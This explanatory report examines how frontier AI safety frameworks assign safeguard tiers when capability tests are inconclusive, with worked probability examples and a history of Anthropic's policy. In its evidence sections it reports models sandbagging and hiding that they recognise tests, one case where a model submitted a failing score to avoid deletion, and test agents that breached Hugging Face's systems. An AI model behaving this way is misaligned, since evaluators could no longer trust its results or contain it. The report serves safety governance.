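# Default-to-Higher-Tier Clauses in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

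## Capability thresholds, safeguard tiers and what a test can show

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections the company will put in place if it does. Under a default-to-higher-tier clause, the company handles doubtful cases by giving the model the stronger protections unless it can show that the model does not need them.

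Capability tests often leave it unclear which safeguards a model needs. Suppose a developer tests a new model, due for release in two weeks, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The model scores above the level the testers had marked as worrying on some tests and below it on others, and the experts who read the transcripts disagree. Which safeguards apply depends on how the developer's framework connects thresholds, tests and safeguards, and on whether it covers inconclusive results.

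### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The documents differ a good deal, and only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds.

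The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. To do this, a developer must be able to tell which tiers its model has not reached, which is often difficult.

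*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes the mechanism as Google DeepMind first adopted it. The company identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm and sets the capability threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them. It tests its models often enough to get a warning before one reaches the threshold, and applies a mitigation plan when a model triggers the warning. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's first policy added a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

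A threshold is a written description of an ability, not a score. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two biological thresholds if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a model that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

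Both definitions depend on uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. The companies use different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. If the baseline is fixed in the past, a model can cross the threshold even when it adds nothing to what a rival's chatbot already offers.

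Each threshold leads to a safeguard tier, the set of protections a company attaches to it. The three companies label these things differently.

| Company | Label | What the label names | What it brings with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-2, ASL-3 (AI Safety Levels) | A set of safeguards | ASL-2 was the baseline; ASL-3 adds filters on weapons-related requests and tighter security |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | A capability threshold and the matching standard of safeguards | High: safeguards before release, security controls already in development. Critical: full safeguards during development too |
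| Google DeepMind | CCL (Critical Capability Level), TCL (Tracked Capability Level) | A capability threshold | CCL: mitigations and a written safety case. TCL: a lighter process for significant but less than severe harm |

Anthropic's 2023 policy used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 the company has used it only for safeguards. A model under ASL-3 protections is therefore not necessarily one that Anthropic has found to be dangerous. In its 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic kept the term for its current protections but stopped using it to define future tiers because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

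A company could avoid the problem by applying the highest tier of safeguards to every model, but Dragan and colleagues conceded that stronger measures may slow innovation and narrow access to useful abilities. Before the release of Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

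### Deployment safeguards and security safeguards

Deployment safeguards limit what people can do with a model through the company's own products. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitor accounts, and reserve some abilities for users whose identity they have checked. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft and tampering. Deployment safeguards depend on this security, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses. For this reason, Google DeepMind treats weight security as important for any model that passes a misuse threshold. It grades security on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It calls for a level it names "2+" at its thresholds for weapons, cyberattack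 and manipulation, and for level 4 when a model can fully automate AI research.

Security generally takes longer to build than a filter because it has to cover every machine, staff account and research job that touches the weights. It also has to be in place from the day the weights are worth stealing, since a later patch can't recover a stolen copy. A filter sits at one point, between the user and the model, and the developer can tune it for a single product and patch it after release when someone finds a way around it.

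OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) illustrates the work that tightening safeguards can involve. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then isolated the environments in which its models execute code, restricted their access to the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. It reported that these changes required substantial engineering work, came at great cost and delayed research. Weeks later, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments.

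This is one company's account, and it concerns the containment of models as much as the theft of weights. Nor does it show that security always lags. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, ten days after that post, and its protections against misuse of Astra had themselves taken several weeks. The lag is clearer at the highest security levels, where nobody yet has a finished design. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects to find ways of defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. A developer with two weeks to go can still tighten a filter but cannot do that research.

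### Why a low score is a lower bound

Testers try to find out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. If OpenAI intends to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since outsiders will be able to do the same.

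Even thorough testing finds only part of what a model can do. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the abilities that may emerge in real use. Let *C* be the most that a determined user could get out of the model, *M* what the testers got out of it, and *T* the threshold, all on the same scale. The user could also use the testers' method, so *M* ≤ *C*. If *M* ≥ *T*, then *C* ≥ *T*, and the model has reached the threshold. If *M* < *T*, *C* could still be on either side of *T*. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, the testers need a separate reason to believe that the shortfall *C* − *M* is smaller than the remaining distance *T* − *M*.

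That shortfall is hard to estimate. Someone may write a better scaffold a month after release. Attackers may also try harder than the testers did, which Google DeepMind gives as a reason for conservative testing. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects no outsider to put in significantly more effort than its own staff, so it can draw on its own experience of how much its models speed up the work. A model may also sandbag, performing worse under test than in use. OpenAI proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true capability. Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold buffer between tests and threshold, but Anthropic withdrew the number in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

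The inequality also assumes that the test measures the ability named in the threshold, but it usually does not. OpenAI tests biological knowledge across five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that cannot troubleshoot a procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that can may still fail to help the novice elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, accordingly says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has.

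Tests understate a model's capability when elicitation is weak, and can overstate its danger when the proxy task is easy. Laboratory studies, and trials in which novices attempt parts of the task with a model's help, measure uplift more directly, but they take time and money, so a developer may have results from only a few. A model near the threshold is likely to produce mixed results.

### The four states of a model

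A model can have one of four statuses for any given threshold. It is ruled in if the developer has positive evidence that it is past the threshold, and ruled out if the developer has shown, to a stated standard, that it is not. It is undetermined if the developer has tested it but can support neither finding, and untested if nobody has run the relevant tests on that version.

A model's classification can change while its abilities stay the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, so Astra's status was undetermined. In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

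Untested models are surprisingly common because developers produce many versions of each model and full testing is expensive. Google DeepMind may skip a full assessment for a later version that shows no material gain in ability, or for a release to a few trusted testers.

Many frameworks attach their safeguards to models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces Amazon's version, which applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed. A ruled-in model meets this condition and a ruled-out model doesn't, as intended. But an undetermined model also fails to meet it, because the evaluations have demonstrated nothing, as does an untested model, because there were no evaluations. The rule therefore treats models whose capabilities are unknown the same way as models found to be safe. Worse, a developer that tests less,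 or elicits less, takes on fewer duties. Magic, a smaller developer, promises stronger security once it observes evidence that its models are proficient in a dangerous area. That condition is easier to meet and would catch some undetermined models, but it still misses a model that nobody has examined.

People deciding whether to release a model in two weeks need a rule that depends on something they know. A framework doesn't give them one if "reach" describes the model rather than the developer's knowledge. On that reading, if Astra had the ability on 7 August, it had reached the threshold by then, whatever anyone could prove. The framework would therefore cover undetermined and untested models, but nobody could tell whether its duty was in force for them.

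A model whose status is in doubt can still get some protection. OpenAI undertakes to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding, and Google DeepMind applies some mitigations ahead of its thresholds where it thinks them appropriate. But starting work on a safeguard early does not commit a developer to having it running at release. If a framework requires higher-tier safeguards only for models that have demonstrably crossed a threshold, the developer with the mixed biological results could release its model in the lower tier without breaking any commitment. To prevent that, the framework has to assign undetermined and untested models to a tier in advance.

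## The default-to-higher-tier clause and the argument for it

A default-to-higher-tier clause puts a model in the higher tier if the model is untested or its tier is undetermined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability thresholds as conditions for going ahead with a risky activity. A developer may proceed if its model is below the threshold, or if the model is above it and has adequate safeguards. Under the clause, the developer can't claim that its model is below the threshold merely because nobody has proved otherwise.

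For the developer with the mixed biological results, the clause might read as follows. Until the head of safety finds, from completed tests, that the model is very unlikely to have reached the biological threshold, the company will release it only with the higher tier's safeguards and will keep those safeguards in place.

### The five parts of a clause

The trigger is the state of the evidence that puts the default into effect. In the invented clause, the trigger is the absence of a finding, so the default covers models with no tests, incomplete tests or conflicting results. If the trigger were "inconclusive results after full testing", a developer could keep a model in the lower tier by never finishing the tests.

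The required showing is the case a developer must make to keep a model in the lower tier. Courts distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, from the standard of proof, which determines how much evidence is enough. A default puts the burden on the developer, but this achieves little if the standard is low. If the developer can meet the standard by reporting that its tests found nothing alarming, undetermined models return to the lower tier.

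The clause needs to specify who judges whether the developer has made its case. If the developer hasn't, the clause also needs to specify which safeguards apply, from what date, and whether training may continue in the meantime. A developer that can't show that its model is below one threshold may also be unable to show that it is below the next. The Anthropic policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026 therefore paired the upgrade to ASL-3 with a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

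The last part specifies what later evidence would let the developer return the model to the lower tier. For example, a laboratory trial might finish six months after release and show that the model gives novices no real help. Without this part, the model would stay in the higher tier despite that result, and the developer would have little reason to pay for the trial.

A default applies only where a framework sets a threshold. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that Anthropic named highly persuasive models as a potential risk but left them out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough. They think poor understanding is no reason to leave a risk out. A default requires a developer to add safeguards if it doesn't know whether its model can help build a weapon, but not if it has set no threshold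 for persuasion because it doesn't know how to define the dangerous kind.

### Similar provisions

A safety buffer is a margin between the capability level that triggers a warning in tests and the capability threshold itself. It gives the developer time to act before a model becomes dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a buffer assumes that weaker "precursor" abilities appear first, that testers can detect them, and that the gap before the dangerous ability is wide enough. A model could cross that gap between two tests. Both abilities could also appear together, for instance if a better elicitation method improves both. A buffer sets a lower, safer threshold, but the developer may still be unable to tell whether its model has crossed it, and the buffer does not specify what happens in that case.

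An alert threshold is an evaluation result that triggers further investigation. If that investigation is inconclusive, the model still has no tier. Frameworks can combine the two provisions, using an alert threshold to trigger the investigation and a default clause to assign the higher tier if the investigation does not settle the question.

Developers also promise to start preparing safeguards early. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks. The company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. This promise concerned the company's readiness, so a model at the checkpoint could remain in the lower tier even if the security work was late.

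The one-off precautionary classification is the provision hardest to tell from a default. A company announces that it will treat a model as past a threshold, although it hasn't found that it is. The model's users get the same protection as under a default. But under a default, the higher tier would have applied even without an announcement, and releasing the model without that tier's safeguards would have broken a rule. A company that acts voluntarily can decide differently next time without breaking any commitment. Companies also take smaller voluntary precautions. For example, Anthropic (2026) began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models because it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that they had reached its threshold for automated research.

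### The argument from unequal costs

The argument for a default starts from the claim that missing a dangerous capability does more harm than guarding a harmless model. A company that adds unnecessary safeguards loses some money and annoys some customers, but it can remove the safeguards later. If it leaves a dangerous model unguarded, it may contribute to an attack or have the model's weights stolen, and it cannot undo either. Developers choose their thresholds with such harms in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, which include that its severe harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied.

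This premise can hold even if the model is probably safe, because a small chance of a large enough harm can justify the safeguards. Other industries reason the same way. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the risks that regulators tolerate for accidents killing at least a thousand people. The maximum tolerated risk ranged from one such accident in ten thousand years to one in ten billion years. The paper tentatively suggests that AI companies set their safety levels based on those figures.

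The second premise is that tests tend to understate what a model can do. This matters because errors that were equally likely in either direction would give no reason to distrust clean results in particular. The shortfall can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When researchers on another project gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on agentic tasks, in which the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

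More recent tests suggest that the problem has persisted as models have improved. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 through two simulated cyberattacks. Raising the limit on the text a model could process and produce during an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to achieve this. In another set of cyber tests, AISI found that newer models made better use of large token budgets than older ones. A developer that uses last year's model to estimate how much its tests understate capability may therefore allow too little for this year's model.

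Models may also sandbag. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test may not sandbag on it, and the evidence on sandbagging is mixed. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's research by the law firm CMS, reports that models can sandbag when prompted but that AISI had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. However, IAPS describes a model that worked out all the right answers and submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. This case shows that spontaneous sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is.

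Deliberate underperformance is also difficult to detect. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrowed a method that psychologists use to expose feigned impairment. People who hide knowledge on a multiple-choice test often score worse than chance because they avoid the right answers. Small language models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

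The premise supports caution only about clean results. It doesn't imply that every worrying result understates the danger, because an easy proxy task can overstate it.

The third premise is that the developer holds most of the evidence and can get more. It has the weights, the versions of the model that don't refuse requests, the transcripts and the engineers who know how to get the best performance from the model. It can also pay for another trial. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the use of the developer's own expertise and resources as a benefit of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If doubt counts in the developer's favour, the developer gains by not reducing it, even though it is the party best able to do so.

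*Affirmative safety* (2024) finds the same allocation in mature high-risk industries, where the manufacturer has to show that its risks are acceptable. Designers of nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. The comparison supports a view about who should carry the burden better than it supports any particular number, because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. It also assumes that a regulator receives the evidence, but under a company's own framework the developer both makes the case and judges it. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

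Doubt about which tier applies should therefore count against the lower one. The main reason is that wrongly choosing the lower tier could do more harm than wrongly choosing the higher one, so even an unlikely danger can justify safeguards. Because tests are weak, a clean result may still leave the danger too likely to ignore. The developer should bear the burden of this doubt because it controls the evidence. But the argument does not yet establish how much doubt is enough to require the higher tier.

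### A worked example

Suppose the higher tier's safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model is past the threshold. A model past the threshold causes an expected harm of 200 units without the safeguards and 100 with them, and a model below the threshold causes none. If *p* is the probability that the model is past the threshold, the total expected loss is 200*p* in the lower tier and 1 + 100*p* in the higher tier. Defaulting to the higher tier therefore gives a lower expected loss when *p* exceeds 1%.

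More generally, if the safeguards cost *c* and prevent a fraction *r* of a harm *H*, the higher tier is worthwhile when *p* > *c*/(*rH*). Quality control uses an equivalent rule. In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), the manufacturer approves a process if its probability of failure is no more than the cost of a false rejection divided by the combined cost of a false rejection and a false acceptance. In the AI example, guarding a safe model wastes 1 unit. Leaving a dangerous one unguarded loses a net 99 units, because the safeguards would have prevented 100 units of harm at a cost of 1. The limit is therefore 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

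Suppose that before testing, the developer puts the chance that its model is past the threshold at 10%. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and falsely flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test gives a clean result to 20 of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones, so a model with a clean result has a 20 in 740 chance of being dangerous, or 2.7%. That is well below the initial 10% but still above 1%, so the developer has not ruled out that the model is dangerous.

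If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, only 5 of them get a clean result, along with the same 720 safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous falls to 5 in 725, about 0.7%, and the developer may keep the model in the lower tier.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Result | Chance that the model is past the threshold | Cheaper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | 10% | Higher |
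| 80% | Clean | 2.7% | Higher |
| 80% | Flagged | 31% | Higher |
| 95% | Clean | 0.7% | Lower |
| 95% | Flagged | 35% | Higher |

Even a flagged model is probably safe on these numbers. The developer applies the safeguards because of the harm the model could do if it is not safe, so putting a model in the higher tier does not mean the developer believes it is dangerous.

A developer with only the weaker test might run a second one. Two clean results from tests that each catch 80% of dangerous models would also bring the chance down to about 0.7%, if the tests miss models for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same poor scaffold, the second may miss the same models as the first, leaving the chance close to 2.7%.

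### Objections to the default

The safeguards will sometimes block legitimate work, and under a default some of the people affected will be using a model that was never dangerous. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. The comparison already includes this cost in *c*, and developers can reduce it by aiming filters at a narrow set of requests and giving vetted users a less restricted version, which Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for. But the cost can still change the answer. If refused work raises the cost of the safeguards from 1 to 5, the limit rises to 5%, and the clean result from the weaker test is enough to keep the model in the lower tier. For a model that vaccine researchers use every day, a developer should work out this figure before adopting the default.

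A default also gives two kinds of model the same label, so an outsider who sees only the tier can't tell the example's clean model, at 2.7%, from its flagged one, at 31%. Anthropic (2026) encountered a version of this problem. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its biological results fell in a "zone of ambiguity" where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low and couldn't argue strongly that it was high either. It adopted safeguards as a precaution, but had only a weak case for anybody else to do the same. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it adopted ASL-3 protections.

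Developers can address the labelling problem by publishing each tier with the reason for it, and saying whether they found that the model needed the higher tier or merely failed to rule that out. Better labels would not have given Anthropic the evidence it lacked, though, because the uncertainty came from the tests and would have existed without a default. A default can't serve as a warning to the rest of the world, and a company that uses it as one will probably be disappointed.

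Another worry is that developers will stop testing. With the weaker test in the example, the higher tier is cheaper whatever the result, so a developer interested only in choosing a tier would have no reason to pay for the test. Defaulting to the lower tier would be worse, because developers could also avoid the safeguards by skipping the tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) already described very little investment in testing for dangerous capabilities compared with spending on more powerful models.

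A default rewards tests that are good enough to clear a model. Over the 1,000 models in the example, the better test lets the developer release 725 in the lower tier and save 725 units of safeguards. Five of those models are dangerous, and leaving them unguarded adds 500 units of expected harm, so society gains 225 units overall. But the developer keeps the savings while other people bear most of the harm, so it gains from claiming that its test catches 95% of dangerous models when the true figure is 80%. The default strengthens both the incentive to test and the incentive to exaggerate how good the test is, so the clause has to specify what the developer must show and who decides whether it has shown it. Requiring an assessment against the next threshold also gives the developer a reason to keep testing models that are already in the higher tier.

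The objection from competition is harder to answer because some tiers are far more burdensome than a filter. If moving up means months without a product, *c* might be 50, and with the other figures unchanged the default would be worthwhile only for models more likely than not to be past the threshold. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic could not protect its weights against state-backed attackers in the time it expected to have unless it paused development, potentially for years, or slowed it about as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls. GovAI also reports Anthropic's view that a careful company which falls behind may leave less responsible ones in the lead, in which case its caution would also affect people outside the company.

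One reply is that higher tiers usually guard against greater harms. If *H* rises fiftyfold along with *c*, the limit stays at 1%. This reply works only if the safeguards still prevent a good share of the harm, which is doubtful when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. A law that applied the same default to every developer would address the competitive disadvantage directly. METR's original 2023 proposal offered a weaker remedy. It let a developer continue if others posed unacceptable risks, provided the developer said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky came to think this language relied on evaluations revealing danger more clearly than they do. A company can't honestly announce that an undetermined model is dangerous. The cost argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that a company can adopt at moderate expense. A developer can accept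 it for ASL-3 without accepting it for a tier that would halt its work.

All of this depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* noted a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk. Even small doubts about a test's accuracy can change the conclusion. Suppose the developer believes that its test catches 95% of dangerous models but allows a one in five chance that it catches only 80%. A clean result then leaves a 1.1% probability that the model is dangerous, and the developer can no longer rule that out. People also disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about thresholds for choosing which companies to audit, where some would rather accept needless audits and others missed dangers.

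Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess", and that others can then criticise and improve the number. A company that refuses to estimate still has to choose a tier, and its choice implies some view of the odds. The estimate can also be rough. In the example, the company only has to know whether the probability is above or below 1%, and for many models that will be clear.

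Barnett and Thiergart raise the harder version of this objection, arguing that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. If no test can ever rule a capability out, a default puts every model in the higher tier permanently. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where testers only have to find more of what the model can do than attackers could. Testers might manage this if they have versions of the model that attackers lack, and if the company's security keeps attackers from getting them. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that a developer can argue conservatively from inability if it demonstrates a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even though better scaffolds may still appear. That margin shrinks as models approach the threshold, and the developer then needs a test whose rate of misses it can defend.

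## Anthropic: the promise to act as though a threshold is passed

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Only versions 2.0 to 2.2, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, contain a full default-to-higher-tier clause. Version 1.0 had a narrower rule that applied only after a test had given a warning. The five versions from the February 2026 rewrite onward have no such clause, though Anthropic's current threshold definitions keep some of the clause's caution.

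### Version 1.0: pausing after a warning sign

Anthropic (2023) designed its tests, which it called "warning signs", to trigger before a model became dangerous. It measured the safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally able model without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic would start to worry. The company would repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

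Training could continue while staff ran the tests because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the threshold lies at 600 units of effective compute, so that the test triggers at 100. A model that doesn't trigger it at 99 units is next tested at 396. It triggers the test then, but would still have to grow by about half to reach the threshold. This calculation assumes that the test triggers where it should.

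If the next level's containment measures (mainly security for the weights) were ready, Anthropic would then switch them on and continue training. If they weren't, it had to pause training and analyse the model. If it confirmed that the model neither posed the next level's risks nor came close, it could resume training and would write better tests. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the measures existed. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

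None of these branches covered an inconclusive analysis. But the pause was already in force, and Anthropic could lift it without new safeguards only by confirming that the model was safe. A model that had triggered a warning therefore stayed on hold if the analysis was inconclusive. This was a real default, but it applied only after a worrying test result.

Under version 1.0, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless a test gave a warning, however poor the test was. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do, and it committed to testing with close to its best elicitation methods. After its first year under the policy, however, it reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the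 sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal, which may well be right, but version 1.0 did not make a model's tier depend on whether the risk was minimal.

Anthropic came closest to removing doubt in its test for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. It listed five provisional tasks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source model, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Because this score was part of the threshold's definition, there was almost no model for which Anthropic could not determine whether the threshold had been reached. A year later the company decided that abilities at this level did not require ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to further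 testing. It never had a comparable score for biological weapons, where it called the evaluations "fundamentally difficult".

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: the required showing

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It argued that such tests might miss new risks or trigger far below the level that mattered, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could keep a model in the lower tier only by making an affirmative case that the model was far enough from every threshold, whereas under version 1.0 a model stayed there unless a test triggered.

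The full procedure applied to models that a preliminary check had found "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo it. Anthropic had to show that such a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible "post-training enhancements", which are techniques for improving a model's capabilities after its initial training. Anthropic considered a technique widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a large custom system. The company accounted for these enhancements because a thief, or a customer using Anthropic's fine-tuning service, might improve the model in the months after testing.

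The required showing had four parts, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept unchanged. Anthropic first had to map the threats by identifying who might cause the harm, by what route, and which missing skills currently stop them. It needed a compelling case that it had found the most likely and most serious routes, and that no untested route carried a substantial share of the risk. A developer that thoroughly tested whether a model could help make a pathogen, but ignored how an attacker would release it, could fail this part even with perfect test results.

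The evaluations had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check that they reflected the model's abilities rather than a flaw in the test. For example, if a model fails a laboratory question because the software cuts off its answer, that failure is not evidence that the model is safe. If outside organisations had tested the model or a similar one, their findings also counted.

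For elicitation, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful help from the model when given enough resources to estimate what realistic attackers could achieve. It assumed that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, so it tested versions without refusal training. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

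The last and weakest of the four requirements was a forecast. Anthropic had to estimate how likely it was that more training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of testing. It asked only for informal forecasts, admitted that the underlying questions were open research problems, and said it hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them.

Anthropic then used a Capability Report to argue, with evidence, that the threshold was sufficiently far away. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the argument succeeded, the model stayed at ASL-2. Otherwise, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards that the threshold called for and assess the model again against the next thresholds up.

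Two other passages confirm that this was a requirement. Anthropic's glossary defined ASL-3 as the standard required when the company could not certify a model as suitable for ASL-2, so ASL-3 applied to every undetermined model. Under the ordinary procedure, the rules on outcomes allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model only if it was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place.

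The promise's requirements depended on which threshold was in doubt. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model could help with weapons, it had to apply both the deployment and the security standards of ASL-3. If it could not rule out that a model could automate an entry-level researcher's job, it had to apply the security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The promise required nothing for cyberattacks, because Anthropic had listed them as a capability to investigate and had set no threshold.

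The weak point in the wording was the standard of proof. Anthropic had to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold but gave no figure. In the worked example above, a flagged model had a 31% chance of being past the threshold. Most people would call that unlikely, yet leaving such a model unguarded would do far more expected harm than applying the safeguards. Phrases such as "strong evidence" and "sufficiently far" suggest that Anthropic intended something stricter, but two honest readers of the same Capability Report could have disagreed about whether it met the test.

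The two small revisions in 2025 left the promise unchanged, but the second, version 2.2, reduced the protection it provided by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that its biological scenarios involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, more probably by bypassing the filters than through theft, so the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. With any default of this kind, a company can keep the rule and still change the protection by editing the tier's requirements.

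### Footnote 9 and the follow-up assessment

Anthropic expected the clause to be more than an emergency measure. In a footnote to the clause (number 9 in version 2.2), the company predicted that there might be "a substantial period" when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

Such a period is likely because, as models improve, the case for the lower tier usually fails before there is proof that the higher tier applies. Testers begin to see partial successes, such as a correct diagnosis of a failed experiment, and can no longer say with confidence what the model lacks. Proof that the model can take a novice through the whole task comes later, from slow and expensive trials or possibly from an attack. The status of every model released in between is undetermined. Better tests would shorten the period by letting testers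 clear weaker models for longer and identify dangerous ones sooner.

The prediction held up: by Karnofsky's account, Anthropic was still in this position when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The footnote is in slight tension with the clause it explains. In the main text Anthropic "will" act as though the model is past the threshold, whereas in the footnote it would "choose to implement" the safeguards. The firmer reading is better because the footnote explains the rule and does not amend it. But under the words "to our satisfaction", Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

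The follow-up assessment covered the possibility that a model whose threshold status was undetermined needed more than ASL-3. Anthropic promised to check the model against the higher thresholds by the same procedure, so it bore the same burden of proof.

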